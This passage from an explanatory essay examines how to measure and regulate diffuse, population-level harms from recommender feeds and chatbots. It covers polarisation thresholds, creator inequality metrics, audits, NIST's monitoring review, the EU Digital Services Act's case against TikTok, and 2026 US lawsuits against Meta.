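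The incident records did not reflect this scale. After removing duplicates and composite stories, Mengesha and colleagues found one harm of this kind in the OECD monitor's American records for 2024 and four for 2025. These were suicides and other acts of violence or self-harm, which are far rarer than bad replies.

In the case study, the user numbers and the 0.15% enter both the harm estimate and the exposure estimate, so they largely cancel when harm is divided by exposure, leaving the share of undesired responses. The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation is therefore OpenAI's own test result, averaged over each year and extended to its competitors. Applying OpenAI's result to competitors is riskier for 2025, because OpenAI's share of use fell from around 80% to 60% over the two years.

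### A question about polarisation

For a recommender, the equivalent question might be how many American adults who use a ranked feed every week have a harmful level of hostility towards the other party each year. This question has the right form, but almost every step in answering it is difficult.

Hostility is a matter of degree, so the choice of cutoff can decide the result. Suppose that in one year everyone's hostility on the invented bell curve rises by 0.1 standard deviations, the number of users stays the same, and the hours they spend on feeds rise by 25%.

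| Line for "harmful" (standard deviations above average) | Share above it, before and after | Growth in cases | Change in cases per hour | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% to 18.4% | 16% | −7% | Mitigating |
| 2 | 2.28% to 2.87% | 26% | +1% | Unclassifiable |
| 3 | 0.13% to 0.19% | 38% | +11% | Escalating |

Every row has the same people, feeds and shift. An analyst could avoid the problem by reporting the average shift, but would then have no cases to divide by exposure.

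The number of users also has little room to grow. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 84% of American adults use YouTube and 71% use Facebook. Mengesha and colleagues treat a change of less than about 5% as flat, and their simulation counts any flat trend as unclassifiable. If the number of users is stable, the method could leave hostility unclassified even in a year when it doubled. Their simpler grid would classify the same result as escalating. Measuring exposure in hours, as in the table, lets it vary more, but assumes that an hour of cooking videos counts the same as an hour of political arguments.

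The most serious difficulty is causation. In the chatbot study, the system itself produced the harmful reply, but hostility has many causes. A count of hostile users would include people who would have been hostile anyway, about 89% of those above the hostility threshold in the original ranking-change example. A better estimate of the trend would not remove them from the count, so researchers would still need an experiment or a similar comparison.

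The question is easier to answer about posts: how many of the political posts that the feed shows American users each month attack supporters of the other party? Posts can be counted and labeled by a language model, and the ranking evidently affects which ones appear. The answer would describe what people see, but not how they feel. Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X links the two, but only over a week and with imprecise estimates of the effect.

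### A question about creators

A platform can measure unequal exposure from its own logs, so the evidence belongs in the first tier. Lazovich, Belli and colleagues (2022) did so for Twitter, where most of them worked, in *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics*. They covered the more than 100 million authors who had at least one follower, posted in August 2021, and had at least one post selected for somebody's timeline. They counted an impression for an author when at least half of one of their posts was visible on someone's screen for at least half a second.

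Attention was extremely unequal. For impressions, likes, replies and every other type of engagement measured, the Gini coefficient was above 0.95 and the top 1% of authors received more than 70% of the total. With so many authors, random error was negligible.

The logs also recorded why each post had appeared, so Lazovich and colleagues could compare parts of the recommender. Impressions of posts from accounts that readers followed were less concentrated than impressions of posts recommended from outside their networks, which were especially unequal among authors with few followers. This suggests where to look for a cause, but the researchers could not separate the algorithm's influence from that of the network it worked on.

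Inequality is still awkward to express as a count of harms, because the top 1%'s share describes a whole distribution. An analyst could instead count how many authors who posted received fewer than ten impressions per month. Ten is as arbitrary as any threshold for hostility, but in this case the platform could publish the full distribution and let readers test other thresholds.

Lazovich and colleagues compared several measures and rated the top 1%'s share highest because it was stable and easy to explain. Ratios between the top and bottom of the distribution worked badly. For instance, at least a fifth of authors received no likes, so comparing the top fifth with the bottom fifth meant dividing by zero.

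Just as a platform can look fairer when creators leave, it can look less fair when newcomers join. If 100 creators get 50 views each, the Gini coefficient is 0. If 100 new accounts then join and get no views, it rises to 0.5, although the original creators have lost no views. To avoid this, a platform could follow the same creators from one period to the next and report newcomers separately.

### Asking users and watching feeds from outside

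People without access to the logs can ask users what they experience. The University of Southern California's Neely Center repeatedly surveys a nationally representative panel of American adults for its *Social Media Index* (2023), which had 1,965 participants in its early results. Among other things, the center asks them whether they saw content on each service in the past 28 days that they would consider bad for the world, such as misleading, hateful or needlessly divisive posts.

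Motyl's *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years* reports that 33% of X's users said yes in the survey wave that ended in January 2025, the highest figure for any service, followed by 25% for Facebook. No service's rate had changed significantly since March 2023. Over the same period X lost more than a quarter of its monthly American users, so the number of people reporting such content there probably fell by roughly the same proportion. The grid classes a flat rate with falling exposure as "concentrating", but that label is meant for cases where the remaining users fare worse, and the survey doesn't show that they do.

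A change in who uses a service can also hide a change in the feed. Suppose 33 of 100 users see something they consider bad for the world, and 25 people then leave, including 15 of the 33. The rate falls from 33% to 24% (18 of 75), even if the feed has not changed. Motyl suggests that pressure from advertisers and regulators helps explain some of the improvements in the survey, but acknowledges that the data cannot isolate causes.

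The survey also doesn't record which posts people had in mind. Researchers can fill that gap by linking answers to platform data. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) used a pool that links YouGov survey respondents to the posts they wrote on X, but a study of recommenders also needs the posts they were shown. Piccardi and colleagues had both survey answers and feeds, but for only ten days. A permanent panel could use the same design year after year. Such data is hard to share because of privacy, which is why the YouGov pool is closed to the public.

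People can also donate their data by handing over their account history or by installing software that records their feed, as the participants in Bisbee and colleagues' study of election-fraud videos did. *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media* (2025), a survey of research methods, lists the common weaknesses of such panels: volunteers are not typical users, many drop out, and the software covers phones poorly.

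Researchers can avoid the need for volunteers with a "sock-puppet" audit, in which they create automated accounts, have them behave in set ways and record what the platform shows them. Bartley, Abeliuk and colleagues carried out one such audit in *Auditing Algorithmic Bias on Twitter* (2021). *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) used monitoring accounts on X during the 2024 American election and calculated the Gini coefficient of how often different authors appeared in each timeline. Automated accounts give researchers tight control over behaviour, but they cannot show whether a feed changes people's opinions. Gini coefficients from these audits are also not comparable with Twitter's own, because auditors never see the many authors the feed leaves out.

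Finally, companies can publish indicators themselves, as OpenAI did with its 0.15%. *Fairness through Experimentation* (2020) reports that LinkedIn measures inequality between users in its product experiments, so that engineers can see whether a new feature widens gaps before its full release. This is close to what measuring an aggregate harm requires, but it helps outsiders only if the company publishes the results.

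Outside monitoring can end abruptly when a company withdraws access. The Canadian observatory that tracked Meta's news block collected Facebook data through Meta's CrowdTangle tool until the company closed it on 14 August 2024. *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch* (2025) reports that the team could not arrange a replacement in time, and that Meta's new service did not work with its software. The resulting gap in the data ran through January 2025, so the trend can't show whether anything happened during those months.

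### What NIST found missing

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers the wider problem of monitoring AI systems after release. It draws on three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. It groups monitoring into six categories: whether a system works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what large-scale impacts it has.

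They identify two gaps under large-scale impacts, both of which also affect recommenders. The first is that organisations lack agreed measures of whether a system benefits people. The second is that incident logs do not capture harms spread across a population, for which they cite Paeth and colleagues. Workshop participants also complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, and asked how to monitor over the long term instead of waiting for incidents.

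Rao and colleagues focus on generative AI and limit their scope to an AI system and the components it directly interacts with. They explicitly exclude societal indicators and broader economic trends, so they do not supply the missing measures. This limit is reasonable for such a broad subject, but it leaves out data such as a national survey of hostility or creators' incomes over time. EU law requires some companies to monitor their systems after release, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify how to analyse the data.

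### Gaming the numbers

Participants in NIST's workshops raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being reliable once people are under pressure to improve it. A platform could easily game a measure of exposure, such as the share of impressions that goes to the top 1% of authors. Suppose those authors get 700 million of the platform's 1 billion impressions. The platform could add 400 million impressions for everyone else by placing their posts where users scroll past in half a second. The top share would fall from 70% to 50% (700 ÷ 1,400), though hardly anyone would have gained an audience.

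This is a strong reason not to rely on one figure, especially one that the company both calculates and is judged by. A company would find it harder to improve impressions, reading time and creators' own reports together without helping creators. Surveys can also find what logs don't record. *How negative experiences on social media changed in the last 12 months* reports that Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director at Meta, made this point to the US Senate. But surveys have biases of their own. For example, someone who dislikes X's owner may be quicker to call the platform's content bad for the world.

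Participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data are plentiful instead of where the problem is likely to be. Platforms already log impressions, but surveys of hostility need funding. A monitoring programme that relied on available data would therefore produce plenty of information about attention but little about polarisation.

### Who chooses the indicator

A critic might say that choosing an indicator is a political decision presented as a technical one. A government that tracks hostility between parties treats calm as the goal, although people may be angry about a real injustice. The Neely survey avoids imposing a definition by letting each person decide what is bad for the world, so two users could give opposite answers about the same immigration post and both be using the question as intended. Even using the top 1%'s share as a measure of harm assumes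 that less concentration is better, which Lazovich and colleagues acknowledge as a limit on where such measures apply.

The criticism is correct, but it also applies to incident databases, where the choice is harder to see because it is spread across thousands of decisions by journalists and editors about what deserves attention. When the question is written down, opponents can challenge its population, harm and period, or draw the line elsewhere and recalculate. That protection is lost if analysts choose the line after seeing which trajectory each option gives, so they have to choose it before they see the data.

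### Small groups inside a good average

A harm rate can improve for a population while getting much worse for some of its members. Suppose a platform has 1 million users, including 50,000 teenagers, and each year 4% of the teenagers and 2% of the adults suffer some harm. If the teenagers' rate doubles to 8% while the adults' falls to 1.7%, the total drops from 21,000 people to 20,150, and a published rate for all users would show an improvement.

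Mengesha and colleagues recognise this problem in their own case study, which counts every conversation equally whatever the user's age, although most of the prominent suicide cases involve teenagers. They suggest separate analyses for teenagers and for the character-based chatbots popular with them. Getting enough data is difficult. In a survey of 1,965 people, a group that makes up 5% of the population would have about 98 members. If the share of the group affected rose from 4% to 8%, the number of affected people would rise from about four to eight, which could easily happen by chance. A survey meant to detect harm in a small group has to recruit many more of its members than a representative sample would include.

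The Twitter case study *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (2024) argues that reducing overall inequality may sometimes help disadvantaged groups as well, but a single measure of inequality cannot confirm that it has. For example, if four creators have 10, 20, 30 and 140 plays, the Gini coefficient is 0.5 regardless of which two are women and which two are men. If the women have 10 and 20, they average 15 plays and the men 85. If the women have 10 and 140, they average 75 and the men 25. Lazovich and colleagues therefore present their measures as a supplement to comparisons between groups, which platforms often cannot make because they do not know their users' race or other characteristics. Asking for that information would make small groups easier to protect but also create a sensitive record of who belongs to them.

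## Laws that act without an individual victim

Even a well-measured rise in harm across a population may be useless in court, because most lawsuits need a claimant who can show that they were harmed themselves. Environmental law has ways around this requirement for air and water pollution, and Smuha proposes copying three of them in AI law.

### What environmental law offers

EU countries require an assessment of a project's effects before approving it if it is likely to affect the environment significantly. Members of the public can comment even if the project poses no risk to them personally. Smuha would apply the same idea to AI. A public authority that wanted software to help it decide cases, for example, would first have to assess the effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, publish the assessment and invite comments.

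Environmental law also provides for public monitoring. The European Environment Agency collects independent information on the state of the environment, and Smuha proposes that a new or existing agency do the same for AI's effects on interests such as equality.

Environmental law includes rights that anyone can use. Under the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty, people can obtain environmental information from public authorities without giving a reason, take part in decisions, and challenge decisions that break the rules. Smuha suggests similar rights concerning AI, and would consider extending them to social media platforms that have become part of the public sphere. EU data protection law is narrower. It lets member states allow organisations to complain on their own initiative, but an organisation must still show that someone infringed a particular person's rights.

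Rights like these can be hard to use. A UN committee concluded in 2017 that the EU did not fully comply with the convention's rules on access to justice.

### Why a feed is harder to test than a river

The comparison with pollution works well for harms that appear late, build up gradually and affect each person only slightly, but much less well for measurement. An inspector can estimate how much nitrate a factory adds to a river by comparing samples taken above and below its outfall. The unit is the same in every river, so a law can set a limit in milligrams per litre. But a feed that nearly everyone uses offers no equivalent of the upstream sample, and there is no agreed unit or limit for hostility.

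Smuha recognises this difficulty and suggests dividing abstract interests into parts that can be assessed, as the World Justice Project does in its Rule of Law Index. That would help with monitoring more than with enforcement. An index might show that a country's institutions had deteriorated, but it could not show that one company caused the decline.

A regulator could avoid part of the problem by measuring what a feed shows people instead of how it affects them. Environmental law often limits what comes out of a chimney without requiring proof that the smoke made anyone ill. A similar rule for feeds might limit how often a user gets five videos in a row on the same distressing subject. Platforms can count these runs, though someone would still have to justify the limit.

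Posts also differ from nitrate in that people may want them. A post that makes one reader angry may be true and may give another reader useful information. A limit on a type of post reduces the audience of the people who write it, whereas a limit on a pollutant mainly costs the factory money.

### Four systemic risks in EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, is the closest existing law to these proposals. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Article 34 requires each of them to assess the systemic risks from its service at least once a year, in four categories:

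- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, media pluralism and non-discrimination
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

Platforms must consider how the design of their recommender systems affects these risks, even if nobody has complained. Outside the first category, the risk can come entirely from lawful posts. Polarisation would come under civic discourse, and a gender gap in who sees job adverts would come under non-discrimination. Unequal exposure between creators does not clearly fit any category unless it affects a protected group or the diversity of the media.

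Platforms must also assess risks before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The company in the earlier example could plausibly claim that none of its 20 small ranking changes was critical.

Four further duties follow from the assessment or support it.

| Article | What the platform must do | Limit where the harm is aggregate |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | Reduce the risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures | The Act does not specify how much reduction is enough |
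| 37 | Pay for an independent audit every year | The auditor checks compliance and need not measure the harm |
| 38 | Offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling | It changes the feed only for users who choose it |
| 40 | Give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks | Researchers cannot make the platform run an experiment |

The option without profiling helps people who dislike personalised recommendations, but it is a weak remedy for polarisation because creators would still write for the ranking that everyone else uses. A chronological feed, the most familiar alternative, did not significantly change polarisation in the 2020 Facebook experiment.

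Data access could matter more. Researchers apply through a national regulator and could ask for the results of tests a company has already run. Outsiders lacked such results when they argued about Facebook's emergency ranking changes.

The Act only partly fulfils Smuha's proposals. Platforms must publish their assessments, but the public has no right to comment before they are final. Users and organisations acting for them can complain to a national regulator without proving an injury. For monitoring, the Act relies partly on the European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators. The Board's task is to identify and assess risks and to collect good practice. It must publish a yearly report with the European Commission on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks, and the first came out in November 2025. The Act does not require a standard yearly measure of hostility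 between parties or of the top 1% of creators' share of attention.

### The case against TikTok's feed

The Commission, which enforces these duties, opened proceedings against TikTok on several subjects on 19 February 2024. According to Schjødt's *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*, a law firm's summary, the Commission issued preliminary findings on researchers' access to data in October 2025, and TikTok settled the part on advertising with binding commitments that December.

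The European Commission issued the findings most relevant to recommenders on 6 November 2026. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Officials told journalists that EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

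TikTok accepts in its 2025 risk assessment that repeatedly watching permitted videos on some themes may affect well-being. The case is about how well the company assessed and reduced that risk, and does not depend on any one video being illegal or against TikTok's rules.

Isola (2026) examines the assessment in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* TikTok gave one set of ratings to a broad category that includes rabbit holes, extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rated the severity "Medium-High", the probability "Likely", and the risk remaining after its safeguards "Medium". These ratings do not show how risky rabbit holes are, or whether they are riskier for teenagers than for adults.

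TikTok's main safeguard is software that tries not to recommend a series of similar videos. Isola points out that the company does not say how much repetition it tolerates. TikTok supported its "Medium" rating with removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the safeguard deals with videos that break no rule, so TikTok's removal figures could improve even if users still got just as many permitted videos about sadness in a row.

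In earlier preliminary findings, from February 2026, the European Commission addressed autoplay, endless scrolling and other TikTok features it considers addictive. The Commission said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night, according to text reproduced by the human rights organisation BHRRC. The Commission wants TikTok to phase out endless scrolling, introduce effective screen-time breaks and adapt its recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*.

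Both sets of findings are preliminary. TikTok can examine the evidence and reply, and the Commission consults the Board before it decides. A fine could reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

Even if the Commission wins, it will have established a risk to users' mental health, the kind of cumulative harm to an individual that contributed to Molly Russell's death. An investigator can look for that harm in one person's viewing history. The Commission opened its best-known proceeding on civic discourse, against TikTok, in December 2024, after Romania annulled a presidential election, to examine whether people had manipulated the recommender. If a feed slowly made a country more hostile, investigators would have no such event to start from.

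### Objections to the Act

Kommerskollegium argues that the Act recognises systemic risks but sets no enforceable threshold for acting on them when the content is legal. Without such a threshold, a company cannot know in advance how much damage to public debate would break the law, and a regulator cannot prove that a platform has broken it.

A partial answer is that laws often require "reasonable" conduct without giving a number. Isola argues that the effectiveness of TikTok's safeguards depends on how often, and for how long, users get successive recommendations that are harmful because of their repetition. TikTok could publish those figures with and without the safeguards, and the Commission could judge whether the difference was large enough. This works for rabbit holes because the platform can count recommendations, but it would be much harder for polarisation, which a platform can't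 measure from its own logs.

Critics also object that platforms assess themselves. A company has a reason to choose flattering evidence, and TikTok's use of removal figures shows how a rating can rest on the wrong data. But the company knows its own system best, and developers often prepare environmental assessments for the same reason. The safeguard is that others can check the assessment. In its case on addictive design, the Commission drew on TikTok's internal documents and data, scientific research and interviews with experts. Independent researchers have been a weaker check so far. The Commission has issued preliminary findings against TikTok on access to data, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

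The most serious worry is that platforms may reduce a systemic risk by showing some lawful posts to fewer people. Honest videos about living with depression could lose viewers because a safeguard treats them as part of a harmful series. The danger is greater for political speech, since a regulator that wanted calmer civic discourse could end up deciding how much anger people may express about a war or a tax.

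Rules about repetition are less intrusive than rules about opinions, because a safeguard can space videos out without removing any or favouring a view. This argument works well for rabbit holes but is less convincing for hostility, because software that moves hostile political posts down has to judge what they express. The experiments with calmer feeds moved such posts down for volunteers. To require this for everyone, a government would need much stronger evidence than an average effect of 1.5 degrees on a feeling thermometer.

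### Does the cumulative effect still escape?

In an April 2026 analysis, Kommerskollegium argues that EU law was built to deal with identifiable harm, illegal content and technical safety, so it misses the cumulative effects of lawful systems. Market surveillance authorities oversee products and platform regulators oversee services, but no authority has a clear mandate over long-term effects on society.

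The agency compares this with the history of chemicals law. The EU first regulated particular substances and hazards, then adopted a broader system, REACH, because people are exposed to many chemicals at once. The precedent is encouraging, although chemists could measure the substances more directly than researchers can measure the societal effects of recommender systems.

The Commission's findings on rabbit holes came seven months later and weaken part of this claim. The Commission treats a sequence of individually permitted videos as a possible breach, which is the kind of accumulation the agency said was difficult to address. But the findings concern accumulation in one user's feed. The Act is still largely untested on accumulation across a population, and it may not cover accumulation across companies at all, because Article 34 requires each platform to assess only the risks from its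 own service.

To extend the earlier example, suppose five platforms each raise every user's hostility by 0.05 standard deviations, everyone uses all five, and the effects add up. Each platform alone would push about 284,000 people per 100 million over the line, but all five together would push about 1,731,000. The total is roughly six times the figure for one platform, rather than five, because there are more people closer to the middle of a bell curve. No company would have to calculate that total. The excess fraction would still be only about 43%, so a person above the line could not pass the but-for test even against all five companies at once.

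To close the gap, Kommerskollegium asks for clearer guidance on how the Act's systemic-risk rules apply to influence on behaviour, better access to data and stronger enforcement, rather than a new law. These are sensible first steps, since a new law would have the same measurement problem.

### Three kinds of American lawsuit

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 34. Claimants there have to turn a diffuse harm into something a court recognises, and in 2026 they did so in three main ways.

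The most traditional legal approach is to find an injured person. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman's mental health. It awarded $6 million, according to NewsRadio 630 WLAP's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026), and both companies appealed. In a California negligence case, the claimant generally has to show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial factor but not necessarily the only cause.

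Statistics alone would seldom be enough to support an individual's claim. If Facebook's arrival at American colleges raised depression from 25% to 27% of students, as one disputed estimate suggests, the excess was about 7% of cases. A student with no other evidence could not show that Facebook probably caused their depression. A claimant therefore needs evidence about their own history, which a person who has become 0.05 standard deviations more hostile will not have.

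Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that Meta also disputed the cause of the harm, arguing that the woman was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms. Section 230 is a federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what users post. Content and platform are hard to separate in a recommender, because a ranking has no effect without posts and most posts reach few people without one.

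States can also sue companies under consumer-protection law for misleading the public. New Mexico won the largest penalty this way. A jury found about 43.9 million violations, roughly 20 for every resident, and in October 2026 a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. The case concerned 26 deceptive statements made over more than 11 years about privacy, misinformation, hate speech and other subjects (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). The law allowed up to $5,000 per violation, or nearly $219.5 billion in total, but the judge set the penalty at about $570 per violation.

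Meta objected that the state had never shown that any New Mexican saw the statements, relied on them or suffered harm from them. If the penalty survives the expected appeal, it will show that a state can punish a company without identifying a victim. But the penalty was for deception, so the court did not have to decide whether Facebook's ranking had made anyone more hostile or worse informed.

A group of states also accused Meta of designing its products to be addictive and hiding the harm to young people. Meta settled in August 2026, before the trial reached a verdict, so the case did not establish what had caused the harm. A judge approved the $17.1 billion deal with 29 states (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). The terms include daily time limits and a block on notifications during the school day (Arundel, 2026, *3 things districts need to know*).

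The third option is public nuisance, a claim that someone has unreasonably interfered with a right the public shares. States have long used it against polluters. In a separate New Mexico case, a jury had already imposed $375 million in consumer-protection penalties for harm to children. In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on the state's nuisance claim and ordered Meta to pay $567 million towards young people's mental health. He compared the platforms to factories and the psychological harm to pollution (ABC News, *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta*, 2026).

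Biedscheid's finding about cause concerned the whole state. It called Meta's platforms a "significant contributing factor" in the mental health crisis among New Mexico's young people, according to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026). This is much closer to how an epidemiologist thinks about cause than the question in Los Angeles was, because the state did not have to show which children would have been well without Instagram.

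Biedscheid ordered a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, about three hours a day, along with warnings and other safeguards. He did not restrict autoplay, endless scrolling or algorithmic recommendations. According to ABC News, this was because competitors use the same features, so restricting only Meta's would put it at a disadvantage. The Piñon Post adds that changes to the algorithms could conflict with Section 230 and the constitutional protection of free speech. The first reason is a version of Kahn's puzzle, in which many contributors to a harm can each point to the others. A rule for the whole industry would avoid this problem, but a lawsuit against one company cannot produce such a rule.

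More than 1,600 school districts sought compensation for the same diffuse harm by filing complaints against Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok's owner (Boninger, 2026, *Taken for a Googley Ride*). They argued that addictive platforms had harmed pupils, disrupted schools and forced districts to spend money in response. A district would have had to prove that the platforms caused those costs, but not that they caused any particular pupil's illness. The first case due for trial, from Breathitt County in Kentucky, settled in May 2026. Boninger criticises the district's agreement with Google for entrenching the company's products in the schools and releasing Google from responsibility for future harm.

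| Claimant | What the claimant had to prove about cause | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Young woman, Los Angeles | The companies' conduct was a substantial factor in her harm | $6 million, under appeal |
| New Mexico, deceptive statements | Meta misled users; the judge imposed the penalty without proof that anyone relied on the statements | $25 billion, appeal expected |
| New Mexico, public nuisance | Meta's platforms contributed significantly to a crisis across the state | $567 million and safeguards, appeal expected |
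| 29 states, addictive design and concealment | Not decided | $17.1 billion settlement |
| Breathitt County schools | Not decided | Settled before trial |

Legislatures can regulate recommender systems even when no individual has brought a claim. A California law bars platforms from using algorithmic feeds for children unless their parents consent. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that in August 2026 a federal judge again refused to block the law, holding that algorithms which predict what children will find interesting are not protected speech. In Massachusetts, a judge was sceptical when Meta compared Instagram's design to a newspaper's choice of front page. A law about adults' political feeds would be harder to defend in court, because political speech has the strongest constitutional protection.

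### Harms outside these cases

None of these American cases decided whether engagement ranking polarises voters. In theory, a state could argue that a hostile political climate is a public nuisance, since everyone shares an interest in trustworthy elections. The state would then have to show that ranking contributed significantly to that climate, and Meta could cite the experiments in which switching to a chronological feed did not change affective polarisation. Even if the law allowed the claim, it would be weak on the present evidence.

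Inequality between creators is also absent, since no general rule forbids audiences from concentrating on fewer creators. Discrimination law can address some gaps between groups. In 2022 Meta settled a federal lawsuit over housing adverts by agreeing to change its delivery system, so that the people who saw an advert would more closely match the people eligible to see it. That remedy depends on characteristics such as race and sex, and would not help a creator whose only disadvantage was having few followers.

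New Mexico's penalty depended on the number of violations, not on how much each person lost, so similar penalties might make it easier to act on small losses spread across many users. For example, a state could try to penalise a company for misleading users if it had promised that its autoplay setting would not keep them up late. But if the company had said nothing about sleep, the state would have no false statement to count, even if 10 million people each lost three minutes of sleep a night.
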